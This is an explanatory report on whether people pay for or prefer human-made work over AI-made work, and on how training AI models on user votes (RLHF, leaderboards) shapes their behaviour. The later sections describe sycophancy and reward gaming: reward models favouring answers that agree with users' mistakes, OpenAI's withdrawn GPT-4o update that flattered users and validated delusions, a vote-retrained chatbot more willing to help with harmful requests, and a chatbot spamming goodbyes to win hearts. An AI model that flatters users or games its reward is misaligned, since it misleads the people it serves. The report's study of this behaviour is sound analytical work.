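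Abel and Johnson also asked people whether they would have bid differently if the other kind of author had written the story. Most (61.9%) said no, 36.6% said they would have paid more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would have paid more for AI writing. Among those who favoured human writing, 81.1% said it was more meaningful and 63.9% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. In this group, the AI label lowered quality ratings by half a standard deviation and reading time by a fifth of a standard deviation, but those who saw the label bid about the same as those who thought the story was Brown's.

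### How much the bids can show

Each participant in Abel and Johnson's experiment saw one label and made one set of bids, so the results don't show that a third of them contradicted themselves. Abel and Johnson compared two groups of people who said they valued human writing, with about 120 in each group. If bids in these groups were as spread out as in the whole sample, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 cents, on an average bid of 18 cents. The experiment could therefore have missed a premium of a fifth for human writing.

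The result for the whole sample is more precise, but it has a similar problem. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more. If better ratings cause higher bids at that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the ratings should lower bids by

0.28 × 4.8 ≈ 1.3 cents

The 95% confidence interval for the label's effect runs from a fall of 2.8 cents to a rise of 2.3 cents, which is good evidence against a large premium for human authorship. But the interval includes both zero and 1.3 cents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias in the ratings had no effect on the bids or the small effect one would expect.

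The timing of the bids also matters, because participants were already halfway through the story and may have wanted to know what the professor would say, regardless of who wrote it. A reader who refuses to open a book by a machine never gets that far. Abel and Johnson reply that people decided how long to read from the start, and read the AI-labelled story for about as long as the human-labelled one. But they paid the participants, so reading time is weak evidence of what people would choose to read at home.

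The most anyone could lose was fifty cents. The choice was also private, so people who buy human-made things partly to be seen doing it had no audience. The AI label also changed what participants expected from the ending. Those who saw it were about 8 percentage points more likely to think the professor would use AI, so the two groups were bidding on slightly different imagined endings.

Abel and Johnson checked whether people in the AI group felt short-changed by counting the words they typed in their minute of work. They typed about 22, compared with 19 in the other group, but this difference could be chance once the few most extreme counts are capped. The experiment included no human-written story, so it doesn't test whether people would pay more for a real Jason Brown story than for GPT-4's imitation.

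### Games, prints and songs

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did compare human and AI products, using computer games. People designed simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and another AI model designed games without human help by sending the same agent a single message. Players tried each game and then, by the same bidding method, offered up to $1 to play it for at least a minute instead of a plain black-and-white version. The 1,025 participants included 180 professionals such as game developers and graphic designers.

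In the first study, players bid an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games people had designed. Professionals' games drew higher bids than amateurs' games but lower bids than the AI's. Across the studies, players bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games if they weren't told who had designed each game, and 6.0 cents more if they were. Those who were told correctly recalled the designer for 92.8% of the games, so they had noticed the information. Those who weren't told couldn't tell the games apart, and put the chance that a human had designed them at 59% for AI games and 58% for human games.

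The difference between 6.8 and 6.0 cents is tiny, but judging from the reported p-value, its margin of error is roughly 6 cents either way. Some players may therefore have had a modest preference for human involvement that the experiment was too small to detect. The AI's games still fetched more even when players knew that no human had designed them.

In one version of the experiment, players knew that the human designer would receive their full bid as a bonus, while they themselves would pay at most the random price. Raising a bid by 20 cents would have cost the player about 2 cents on average and given the designer 20. Bids for human games were still no higher, relative to bids for AI games, than when players knew the designer wouldn't receive the money. Probably few players worked out how little a higher bid would cost them, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that concern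 for creators' livelihoods makes people pay more.

However, every game in the experiment involved AI, and even the human games were labeled as designed by a participant working with an AI. Readers in the earlier label experiments marked down prize-winning stories just as much for AI help as for AI authorship, and a player who felt the same way would have had no reason to pay more for the human games. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured whether people will pay for a human to direct the AI. They also doubt that their result extends to markets with stars, such as music and books, where much of the appeal is a particular person.

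Pictures are a better test of whether people will pay for work with no AI in it. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned laboratory auctions of human and AI artworks, using only images whose origin people couldn't guess. *No silver lining*, their 2025 paper on the experiment, reported that consumers were indifferent between the two.

The team then planned a larger experiment, described in *Valuing AI Art* (2026), in which about 1,000 people bid on art prints and mugs with a haiku on them, which the winners keep. Each bidder gets £12, knows whether the images or poems are by people or by AI, and competes with three others. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so, for the same reason as before, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. This time the researchers expected the AI label to lower bids, and chose a sample large enough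 to detect a gap of about 58 pence. The title of their follow-up paper, *A Silver Lining?* (Lane, Pickard and colleagues, 2026), at least hints at some premium for human work.

The clearest sign so far of a premium for human work comes from music. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes two experiments from 2024. In one, an AI label made no difference to how people judged electronic dance music. In the other, which used both pop and dance tracks, listeners thought the AI songs were better than the human ones. But when they learned that AI had made a song, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less to listen to it. The drop came mainly from pop listeners, perhaps because pop fans follow the singer as well as the tune, while dance music has been made with machines for decades.

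The article doesn't give the size of the drop or report whether listeners had to pay what they offered. If they didn't have to, some of the premium may be hypothetical bias, and this result would be more comparable to Abel and Johnson's ratings than to their bids.

### Half the uploads, a sliver of the listening

Deezer, a French music streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures on how much AI music people play. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which make up more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. People could cite the gap between uploads and streams as evidence that listeners hate AI music, or argue that listeners like it because even 1% of a streaming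 service is a lot of music.

The upload figure is evidence of how cheap it has become to make a track. In TechRadar's *What we’re really fighting is people scripting computers*, Deezer's head of research describes people who write programs to generate thousands of songs and upload them in batches. They don't need any one song to be popular because, as Friedrichsen and colleagues point out, a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million streams.

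Many of the listeners aren't people either. Fraudsters set up fake accounts to play their own tracks and collect royalties, and Deezer withholds payment when it catches them. To see how much this matters, suppose that AI tracks have 2% of streams and that 85% of those are fake. The share of streams that are genuine plays of AI music is then

2% × (1 − 0.85) = 0.3%

With the full range of 1–3%, genuine listening to AI music is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all listening. Polskie Radio reported earlier Deezer figures that put AI tracks at about half a per cent of listening, with up to 70% of it fraudulent, which leaves 0.15%. On these figures, genuine listening has either stayed flat or grown as much as threefold. "Up to" adds to the uncertainty because the usual level of fraud may have been lower. If it was 60%, a 2% share would leave 0.8%.

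A genuine share of 0.3% still doesn't measure how many listeners want AI music, because Deezer makes it hard to come across. Deezer (2026) says it keeps AI tracks on the service with a label but excludes them from its automatic recommendations and its own playlists. Anyone who lets the app choose shouldn't hear an AI track unless the detector has missed it. If half of all listening came from those two sources, AI's share of the other half would be 0.6%.

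Many new songs also find their audience through recommendations, so a new track without them will probably do badly whoever made it. A fairer comparison would be with new human artists whom Deezer doesn't recommend either. Most of them presumably get very few plays too, but Deezer's announcement gives no figure for them.

A field experiment on a short-video app suggests how much demand a ranking system can hide. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app ranked these videos higher for a random group of users. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but it rose by 14.75% in that group, and overall use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the app had been showing some users too few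 celebrity videos. Data on what those users watched could not have revealed this, because they could not watch videos that never appeared in their feeds.

None of those videos were AI-generated, as far as the paper reports, but the same problem applies to any content that a platform holds back. Deezer deliberately holds back AI music, so its stream counts can't show how much of it people would play if it competed on equal terms. Suppliers can also hold content back. Friedrichsen and colleagues report that the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel in March 2026 over concerns that AI had helped write it. Readers' choices didn't determine the book's sales after that.

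The size of the catalogue also depends on company policy. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that Deezer plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for months. This would raise the average number of plays per AI track even if listeners' preferences stayed the same.

Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it licenses its AI detector to other companies. This may affect which numbers it publicises, but it is no reason to think they are false.

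### When listeners don't know

People can act on a preference for human work only if they know what they are getting. In 2025 a band called The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its operators confirmed that the music was AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. Those listeners may well have thought the band was human when they chose it or left it playing in a playlist. Their listening doesn't show that they want AI music, but it does show that many of them found the music good enough not to turn off.

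*Your Favorite Creator Isn’t Real* (Moore, 2026) describes a similar case in video, a made-up student called "Janie" whose TikTok account averaged tens of thousands of views per video within a week. But Moore is an investor, and this is a single account chosen because it did well. A TikTok view is also very weak evidence of preference, because the app decides which video comes next.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes an Ipsos poll for Deezer in which 74% of streaming users believed that their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track in their library. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* had put the figure at 43% a few months earlier.

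The 74% and the 57% describe different people, because those who switch services may have unusual tastes or larger libraries. It also doesn't take much AI music to produce the 57%. If each song in a library has a 0.3% chance of being AI-generated, the chance that a library of n songs has at least one is

1 − 0.997ⁿ

If 3 in every 1,000 songs were AI-generated, a library of 280 songs chosen at random would have a 57% chance of containing at least one. Most newcomers could therefore have AI music in their libraries even if it made up only 0.3% of their songs. Deezer could settle this by publishing the average share of AI tracks per library. It would be even more useful to know what people do when they learn that a song they have been enjoying is AI-generated, including whether they delete it.

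### What people pay when AI work is for sale

Subscribers to a streaming service pay nothing extra to play another song, so streams can't show whether they would pay anything extra to hear human music rather than AI music. Buyers in shops that sell individual works pay for each one, but the prices of human and AI work usually differ.

CGTrader sells 3D models to game designers, architects and other professionals. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports that AI made one in six of the models people uploaded, but that these brought in 2.6% of sales and only $1 of every $90 in revenue between June 2025 and May 2026. Dividing the share of revenue by the share of sales shows how cheap they were:

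(1/90) / 0.026 ≈ 0.43

The average AI model that sold went for 43% of the average price on the site. If buyers had thought AI and human models were equally good, the cheaper AI models should have sold better than they did. But new AI uploads compete with a catalogue of more than two million models, many of them presumably from before the site accepted AI work. If AI's share of that whole catalogue were nearer 3% than 17%, its 2.6% share of sales would be unremarkable.

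One in five customers had tried an AI-generated model and found it inadequate, while one in twenty had tried one that worked well. CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, says that buyers don't hate AI but want high quality, so they tend to prefer human-made models "at least at this point". These professionals do act on a preference for human work, but it seems to be a preference for models that work, and it could disappear when the AI-generated ones improve.

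Evidence from stock photographs points the other way. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an image marketplace before and after it let artists sell AI images. According to Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, the site made this change in December 2022 and required artists to label every AI image and keep AI out of certain markets. That let the researchers compare markets with and without AI images. According to the abstract of *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, AI images displaced non-AI images and some of their producers, while the quality and variety of what people bought increased.

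These buyers paid for images that had to be labelled as AI-generated, which is better evidence of acceptance than any number of streams. But they are also easy to please, because someone who needs a picture of a handshake for a company website has little reason to care who made it. And as human producers leave the market, buyers have fewer human-made images to choose from, so later sales of AI images will partly reflect that smaller supply.

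### Who switches on the filter?

A filter that removes AI content should be a very good test of whether people act on a stated preference for human work, because it is free and easy to use. In Deezer's 2026 poll, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, compared with 45% the year before. Deezer announced such a filter in October 2026 and promised it by the end of the year, so nobody can yet compare the 41% with the share of users who turn it on.

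The number of Deezer users who filter out AI music, once it is known, will depend heavily on the default. As Deezer has described it, users must turn the filter on themselves, and most people keep the default, as they did with their pensions. If 5% turn it on, many of the other 95% may never have heard of it or may intend to turn it on but not have done so. If Deezer had instead turned it on for everyone, hardly anyone would turn it off, and the company could present this as evidence that its users had rejected AI music.

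Deezer's users also have less reason than most to turn on a filter for AI music, because the company already keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. The new switch mainly removes them from search results, so a subscriber who dislikes AI music but rarely searches for anything new would notice almost no difference. Deezer could measure the preference better by asking a random sample of users to choose between filtered and unfiltered search, with neither option preselected, and asking them again a few months later.

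Filters for AI content can also remove things that people dislike for other reasons. Pinterest introduced controls on AI images in categories such as beauty and home décor after months of complaints, according to PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage*. People looking for recipes had been clicking on synthetic pictures that led to sites full of advertising that had no recipe. Someone who turns on the filter to avoid those sites may not object to an AI picture of a cake that comes with a recipe.

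## What happens when AI models are trained and released on users' votes?

AI companies use people's choices to build and judge their models. People pick one of two answers or click a thumbs-up, and the company trains its next model to produce more of what they chose. Models trained this way get better at winning votes, sometimes because their answers are better, but length, bold type, cheerfulness and agreement win votes too. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT that had done well with test users.

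### From votes to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes it, people choose which response they prefer from each pair. A second AI model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The company then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly.

Most reward models rest on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it as

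P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where each answer has a hidden strength p, and votes are a noisy reflection of it. Writing each p as eʳ, where r is the answer's reward, turns this into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded votes most likely. If 54 out of 100 people pick answer A over answer B, the best fit is the gap at which the formula gives 54%:

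r_A − r_B = ln(0.54 / 0.46) ≈ 0.16

Public leaderboards usually convert such gaps to the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of winning. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) gives the conversion factor as 400/ln(10), or about 174, so a 54% win rate corresponds to a gap of 28 points.

The reward model is usually a language model itself. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a numerical score, even for answers that nobody has voted on. It bases the score on whatever features the winning answers tended to share, whether or not those features were why people liked them.

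In the last step, the company makes high-scoring answers more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal result as

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard the company pushes. Suppose a model writes in style A half the time and style B half the time, and A has the 0.16 advantage. With β = 1, the trained model uses style A 54% of the time, just like the votes. With β = 10 it's 83%, and with β = 30 it's 99%. A cruder method is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. With four answers, style A would appear 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% of the time if every answer in style A scored even slightly higher than every answer in style B. Training can therefore turn a slight majority preference into something the model does nearly every time.

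### What a 54% win leaves out

Suppose two groups of 100 readers choose between styles A and B. In the first group, everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A with a probability of 54%. In the second, 54 readers love A and can't stand B, while the other 46 feel the opposite. If each reader votes once, both groups give A about 54 votes, and the reward gap is 0.16 either way. Switching entirely to style A would barely affect the first group, but it would leave 46 readers in the second with a style they can't stand.

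*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when judges have different tastes, pairwise choices alone can't identify the underlying groups, however many choices there are, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers. General readers in the imitation study by Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed with one another barely more than chance, but that is consistent with both of the groups above. A single score per answer also can't represent circular preferences. If three judges' rankings combine so that the group prefers K to L, L to M and M to K, the formula gives all three stories the same reward and predicts a tie for every pair.

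The formula also has no way to represent a vote for neither answer. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and can vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that 17.1% of 1.26 million such votes said both were bad. To fit these votes into a ranking, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted each one as half a win for each model, as it did for ties, so a pair of answers voted bad affects the ranking exactly as a tie between two excellent answers does.

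Some votes may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* places votes on a spectrum, from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is presented, to answers people give only because someone asked. According to the paper, the field doesn't yet have tools to tell where on this spectrum a given vote falls.

### Training for the test

A model trained to win votes should do well in a blind comparison, because a blind comparison is another vote. Suppose people's votes depend equally on substance and polish, so that

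reward = substance + polish

If polish is easier to improve than substance, training will mostly improve polish. Suppose a model scores 5 for both, and training raises its polish to 8 but leaves its substance at 5. Its reward rises by 3 units, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that it will beat its earlier version 95% of the time, but readers who care only about substance gain nothing. To detect this problem, a researcher would have to measure something other than votes, because new judges would vote the same way as the old ones, even if the models' names were hidden more carefully.

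This matters for the blind tests of fiction because GPT-4o, one of the models in the imitation study, came from a company that uses human feedback in training. The general readers who leaned towards the prompted AI excerpts may have enjoyed them more, or the models may have been good at pleasing people for the length of a page, and the test can't separate the two. But training on votes probably isn't the whole explanation. MFA-trained readers mostly rejected the same excerpts, and the AI did much better with both groups after further training on novelists' books, which involved no votes.

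### Length, bold type and public leaderboards

Arena's own researchers looked at what wins votes in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γ × style difference))

A large γ means that style is strongly associated with winning, and each model's r is what remains after accounting for style. The length measure is (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, the short chunks of text that models work with. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for more between short answers, giving 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Of the style features, length mattered most. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading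 models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

People still tend to vote for longer answers. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then asked people to compare the chatbots blind. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Part of this preference is probably justified, since a one-line answer to a real question may leave out most of what the person needed.

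The effect of formatting on votes has been measured most thoroughly in French. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They report changes in the odds of winning, which the table below converts into win rates. Each figure is the win rate of an answer with one standard deviation more of a feature than an otherwise evenly matched rival.

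| Feature | Vote after one question | Vote after a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 56.5% | 51.8% |
| Headings | 52.6% | 51.6% |
| Lists | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| Emoji | 50.6% | 51.5% |

Bold type makes much less difference in longer conversations, perhaps because formatting mainly improves the first impression. But the people who choose to continue a conversation may have different questions or tastes. The features also tend to occur together, and over all votes the win rate associated with the extra bold type falls from 54.3% when the analysis considers only formatting to 52.6% when it also includes length and vocabulary. In that second analysis, a more varied vocabulary has a slightly higher win rate, 53.9%, and it keeps most of its advantage in longer conversations.

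Leaderboards now commonly correct for style. According to Huang and colleagues, the corrected ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Arena's researchers extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. When Zilinskas and colleagues checked the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the style correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

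The French data give no sign that correcting the ranking makes it more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with an index of models' abilities that uses no votes. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after correcting for length and language as well. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be chance. Better models may also organise their answers better, in which case correcting for formatting would understate their quality. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same content with different formatting.

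### Retraining on the votes

Huang and colleagues then gave each of their ten agents the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. They compared the chatbots with one that NVIDIA had trained from the same starting model, correcting for length and formatting. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's chatbot or moved further ahead of it. The median gain was 28 points, equivalent to going from an even match to a 54% win rate.

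The chatbots' scores on ability tests hardly changed, and those that gained most with voters weren't the ones that improved most on the tests. The median length of answers from one chatbot, trained by a DeepSeek model, rose from 61 tokens to 508 after retraining. Its expected share of votes against NVIDIA's chatbot rose from about 23% to 45%, even after correcting for style. Another chatbot became much more willing to help with harmful requests.

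The experiment shows that a model can become more popular without getting better at the things developers usually test. It doesn't show that voters were fooled, because the ability tests mostly check one skill in a fixed format, and someone who gets a full answer instead of a curt one may well be better off. Some of the gains may also have come from more training, since no group of agents got the extra three days without the votes.

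### Agreement, hearts and goodbyes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage it. They took factual questions and added a hint of the user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had a higher average score.

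The reward models favoured the truth more often than not, but optimisation pushes the model further towards whatever scores higher. When Shapira and colleagues generated more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others.

How much more often a model agrees with users' mistakes after training also depends on how often it did so before. Suppose training multiplies the odds of agreeing with a mistake by 7. A model that agreed 20% of the time will now agree 64% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will now agree 7% of the time. The risk is therefore fairly low where a model already strongly favors the correct answer, but few models strongly favor any answer on questions of taste, politics or the quality of a user's novel.

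Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the people who ask the questions also rate the answers, as chatbot users do when they click a thumbs-up, because someone who believes a mistake will tend to vote for it. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a user's mistake. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another, the penalty equals the difference between the two rewards. The penalty affects the rest of the training as little as possible, but it requires software that can reliably tell when an answer endorses something false.

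Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training on users' reactions, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot with no, some or a lot of weight on that prediction, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. The version with the most weight got 28% more hearts but scored 16% lower on a separate reward model for helpfulness.

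The chatbot also said goodbye too much. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn even though the user hadn't finished.

About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase is roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages. The same million messages contained about 20,000 extra goodbyes. If those goodbyes were twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users evidently liked the cheerfulness enough to tap a heart, but Han and colleagues judged the version with less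 weight on hearts to be better balanced.

### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mistake OpenAI made when updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user feedback probably added to the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

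Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable test results. It gave more weight to the test results and completed the release on 25 April.

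The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a later New York Times investigation, OpenAI called the favoured version "HH", and it won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway. This account is harsher than OpenAI's, which says that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about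 tone and style.

Return visits are in one way better evidence than a thumbs-up, because they take up people's time. But people may return to a flatterer for the same reason Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest keeps eating chips. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People may enjoy flattery at first but find it irritating after many answers, and in at least one trial that followed people for longer, an early appeal did fade.

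The case is a warning about relying on users' votes, but OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published the A/B test results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or how large the new version's advantage was. The problem also predated the update. The Decoder reports that by March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was receiving emails about conversations in which users felt understood as never before, some of which involved delusions. It also reports that the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic.

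OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to the impressions of people who try out a model, and to let volunteers test some models early.

Commercial pressure continued, however. According to The Decoder, OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and adjustable personalities in October 2025 because users missed the friendliness of GPT-4o. The same month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company set out to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some of the users who missed GPT-4o presumably knew what they were asking for. Someone who wants the warmer version back after using both for months has much better grounds for their preference than someone who rates a single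 answer with a thumbs up or down.

### Plans people liked and plans that helped

If a vote is supposed to pick out the more helpful answer, researchers can check it by having people use the answers. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, did this with 126 people and 300 questions, some in maths and some in trivia. For each question, AI models wrote two step-by-step plans for finding the answer. The experiment then worked as follows:

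- Participants saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them solve the question more accurately and quickly, or called a tie.
- The software gave them one of the two plans at random, whichever they had picked.
- They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator or a web search, and had three minutes to answer.

Balepur and colleagues collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. They determined which plan in a pair was more helpful by combining accuracy and speed, using a method from educational testing that accounts for differences in participants' skill.

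The plan most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Six reward models did no better than 60% on either kind of question.

These percentages make votes look a little worse than they are. Only about seven people used each plan on average, so the labels for which plan was more helpful are noisy, and where two plans were about equally good there was no right answer. So even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%. If the questions were split evenly between maths and trivia, the combined figure is about 54%, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

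Another of the paper's results doesn't depend on those labels. The software assigned plans at random, so Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they had picked with people who got the other one. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast. People couldn't reliably pick the better plan even for themselves, so the problem wasn't just that different people need different plans.

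One question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game. Most people preferred a plan that worked with the totals for all 15 games, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right on the first try. Its difficulty is easy to miss until one does the arithmetic. The other plan first divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, which left much smaller numbers to subtract, and everyone who used it got the answer right on the first try.

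Participants also tended to prefer shorter plans, whereas voters on chatbot leaderboards tend to prefer longer responses. Participants knew they would have to carry out the plan, so they may have wanted less work. People therefore don't always prefer length, and a correction for length that works for one kind of task could make things worse for another.

How much this matters for AI content depends on what the content is for. Plans, instructions, explanations of tax forms and perhaps news reports have purposes that researchers can measure, and people can easily prefer the version that helps them less. The main purpose of a poem or a joke is to be enjoyed, so a reader's vote is a much more direct measure of whether it succeeds.

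### The case for votes

Votes are cheap to collect. Visitors to public arenas have cast well over a million without pay, on whatever they wanted to ask. By contrast, Balepur and colleagues spent about $4,000 to find out which plans worked for 300 questions with known answers, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a short story benefited its reader.

Users' votes also limit the influence of developers' tastes. Meta's usual alternative was to pay expert annotators to follow written guidelines, but Han and colleagues point out that the annotators' judgements may not match what ordinary users care about. Even Balepur and colleagues, who are very critical of training on preferences, warn that optimising only for helpfulness would be paternalistic, like making people eat their vegetables.

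Comparisons are fairly stable as well. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models and found that, in 2024, the share of votes saying both answers were bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. The same individuals also grew harsher over time. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share didn't change. Votes between two answers therefore give a more consistent ranking than approval of one answer at a time, although a steady bias towards long answers would also produce consistent rankings.

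Disapproval is probably more informative than approval. OpenAI wrote in the post admitting its mistake that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". People may click a thumbs-up because an answer was correct, kind or flattering, but they rarely complain about an answer that served them well. At Meta, a 10-point rise in the share of thumbs-down among a new user's feedback was associated with 7% lower odds that the user was still active in the second week, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. Some thumbs-down are also unfair, for example when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request or corrects a mistake that the user doesn't want corrected.

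A company can also use feedback to find faults without training directly on it. If many people give a thumbs-down to answers about medication, the company can read those answers and work out what is wrong with them. User feedback helped OpenAI discover, within two days of the release, that it had to withdraw its update.

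## Do first preferences last over weeks of exposure?

In the most detailed trial so far, people's initial preference for a warm chatbot over a cold one shrank by about 60% in four weeks, but they still preferred the warm one. In another month-long study, people who talked to ChatGPT about their lives became more willing to do so again. Both studies are about conversation, and nobody appears to have followed readers of AI stories or viewers of AI pictures for weeks. The evidence on those is therefore indirect, and much of it concerns how similar AI stories are to one another.

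### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

Test users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew, but a short test couldn't show how they would feel about it a month later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how such reactions develop. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the population on age, gender and race, to talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten of those who started the conversations stayed to the end.

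Each person used one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, assigned at random. The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings, confided in the user and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the coldest were formal and impersonal. Kirk and colleagues trained a "steering vector", a list of numbers that makes the model's replies warmer when added to its internal calculations and colder when subtracted. They made the five versions by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They chose this method over a written instruction to be warm, which would have been simpler, because users can get a model to abandon an instruction.

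After every conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. In the first session the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones, and by the 20th their lead was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. There are 19 steps from the first session to the 20th, so the lead at the end was

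11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4.2 points

Slightly less than half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people growing to like the cold ones.

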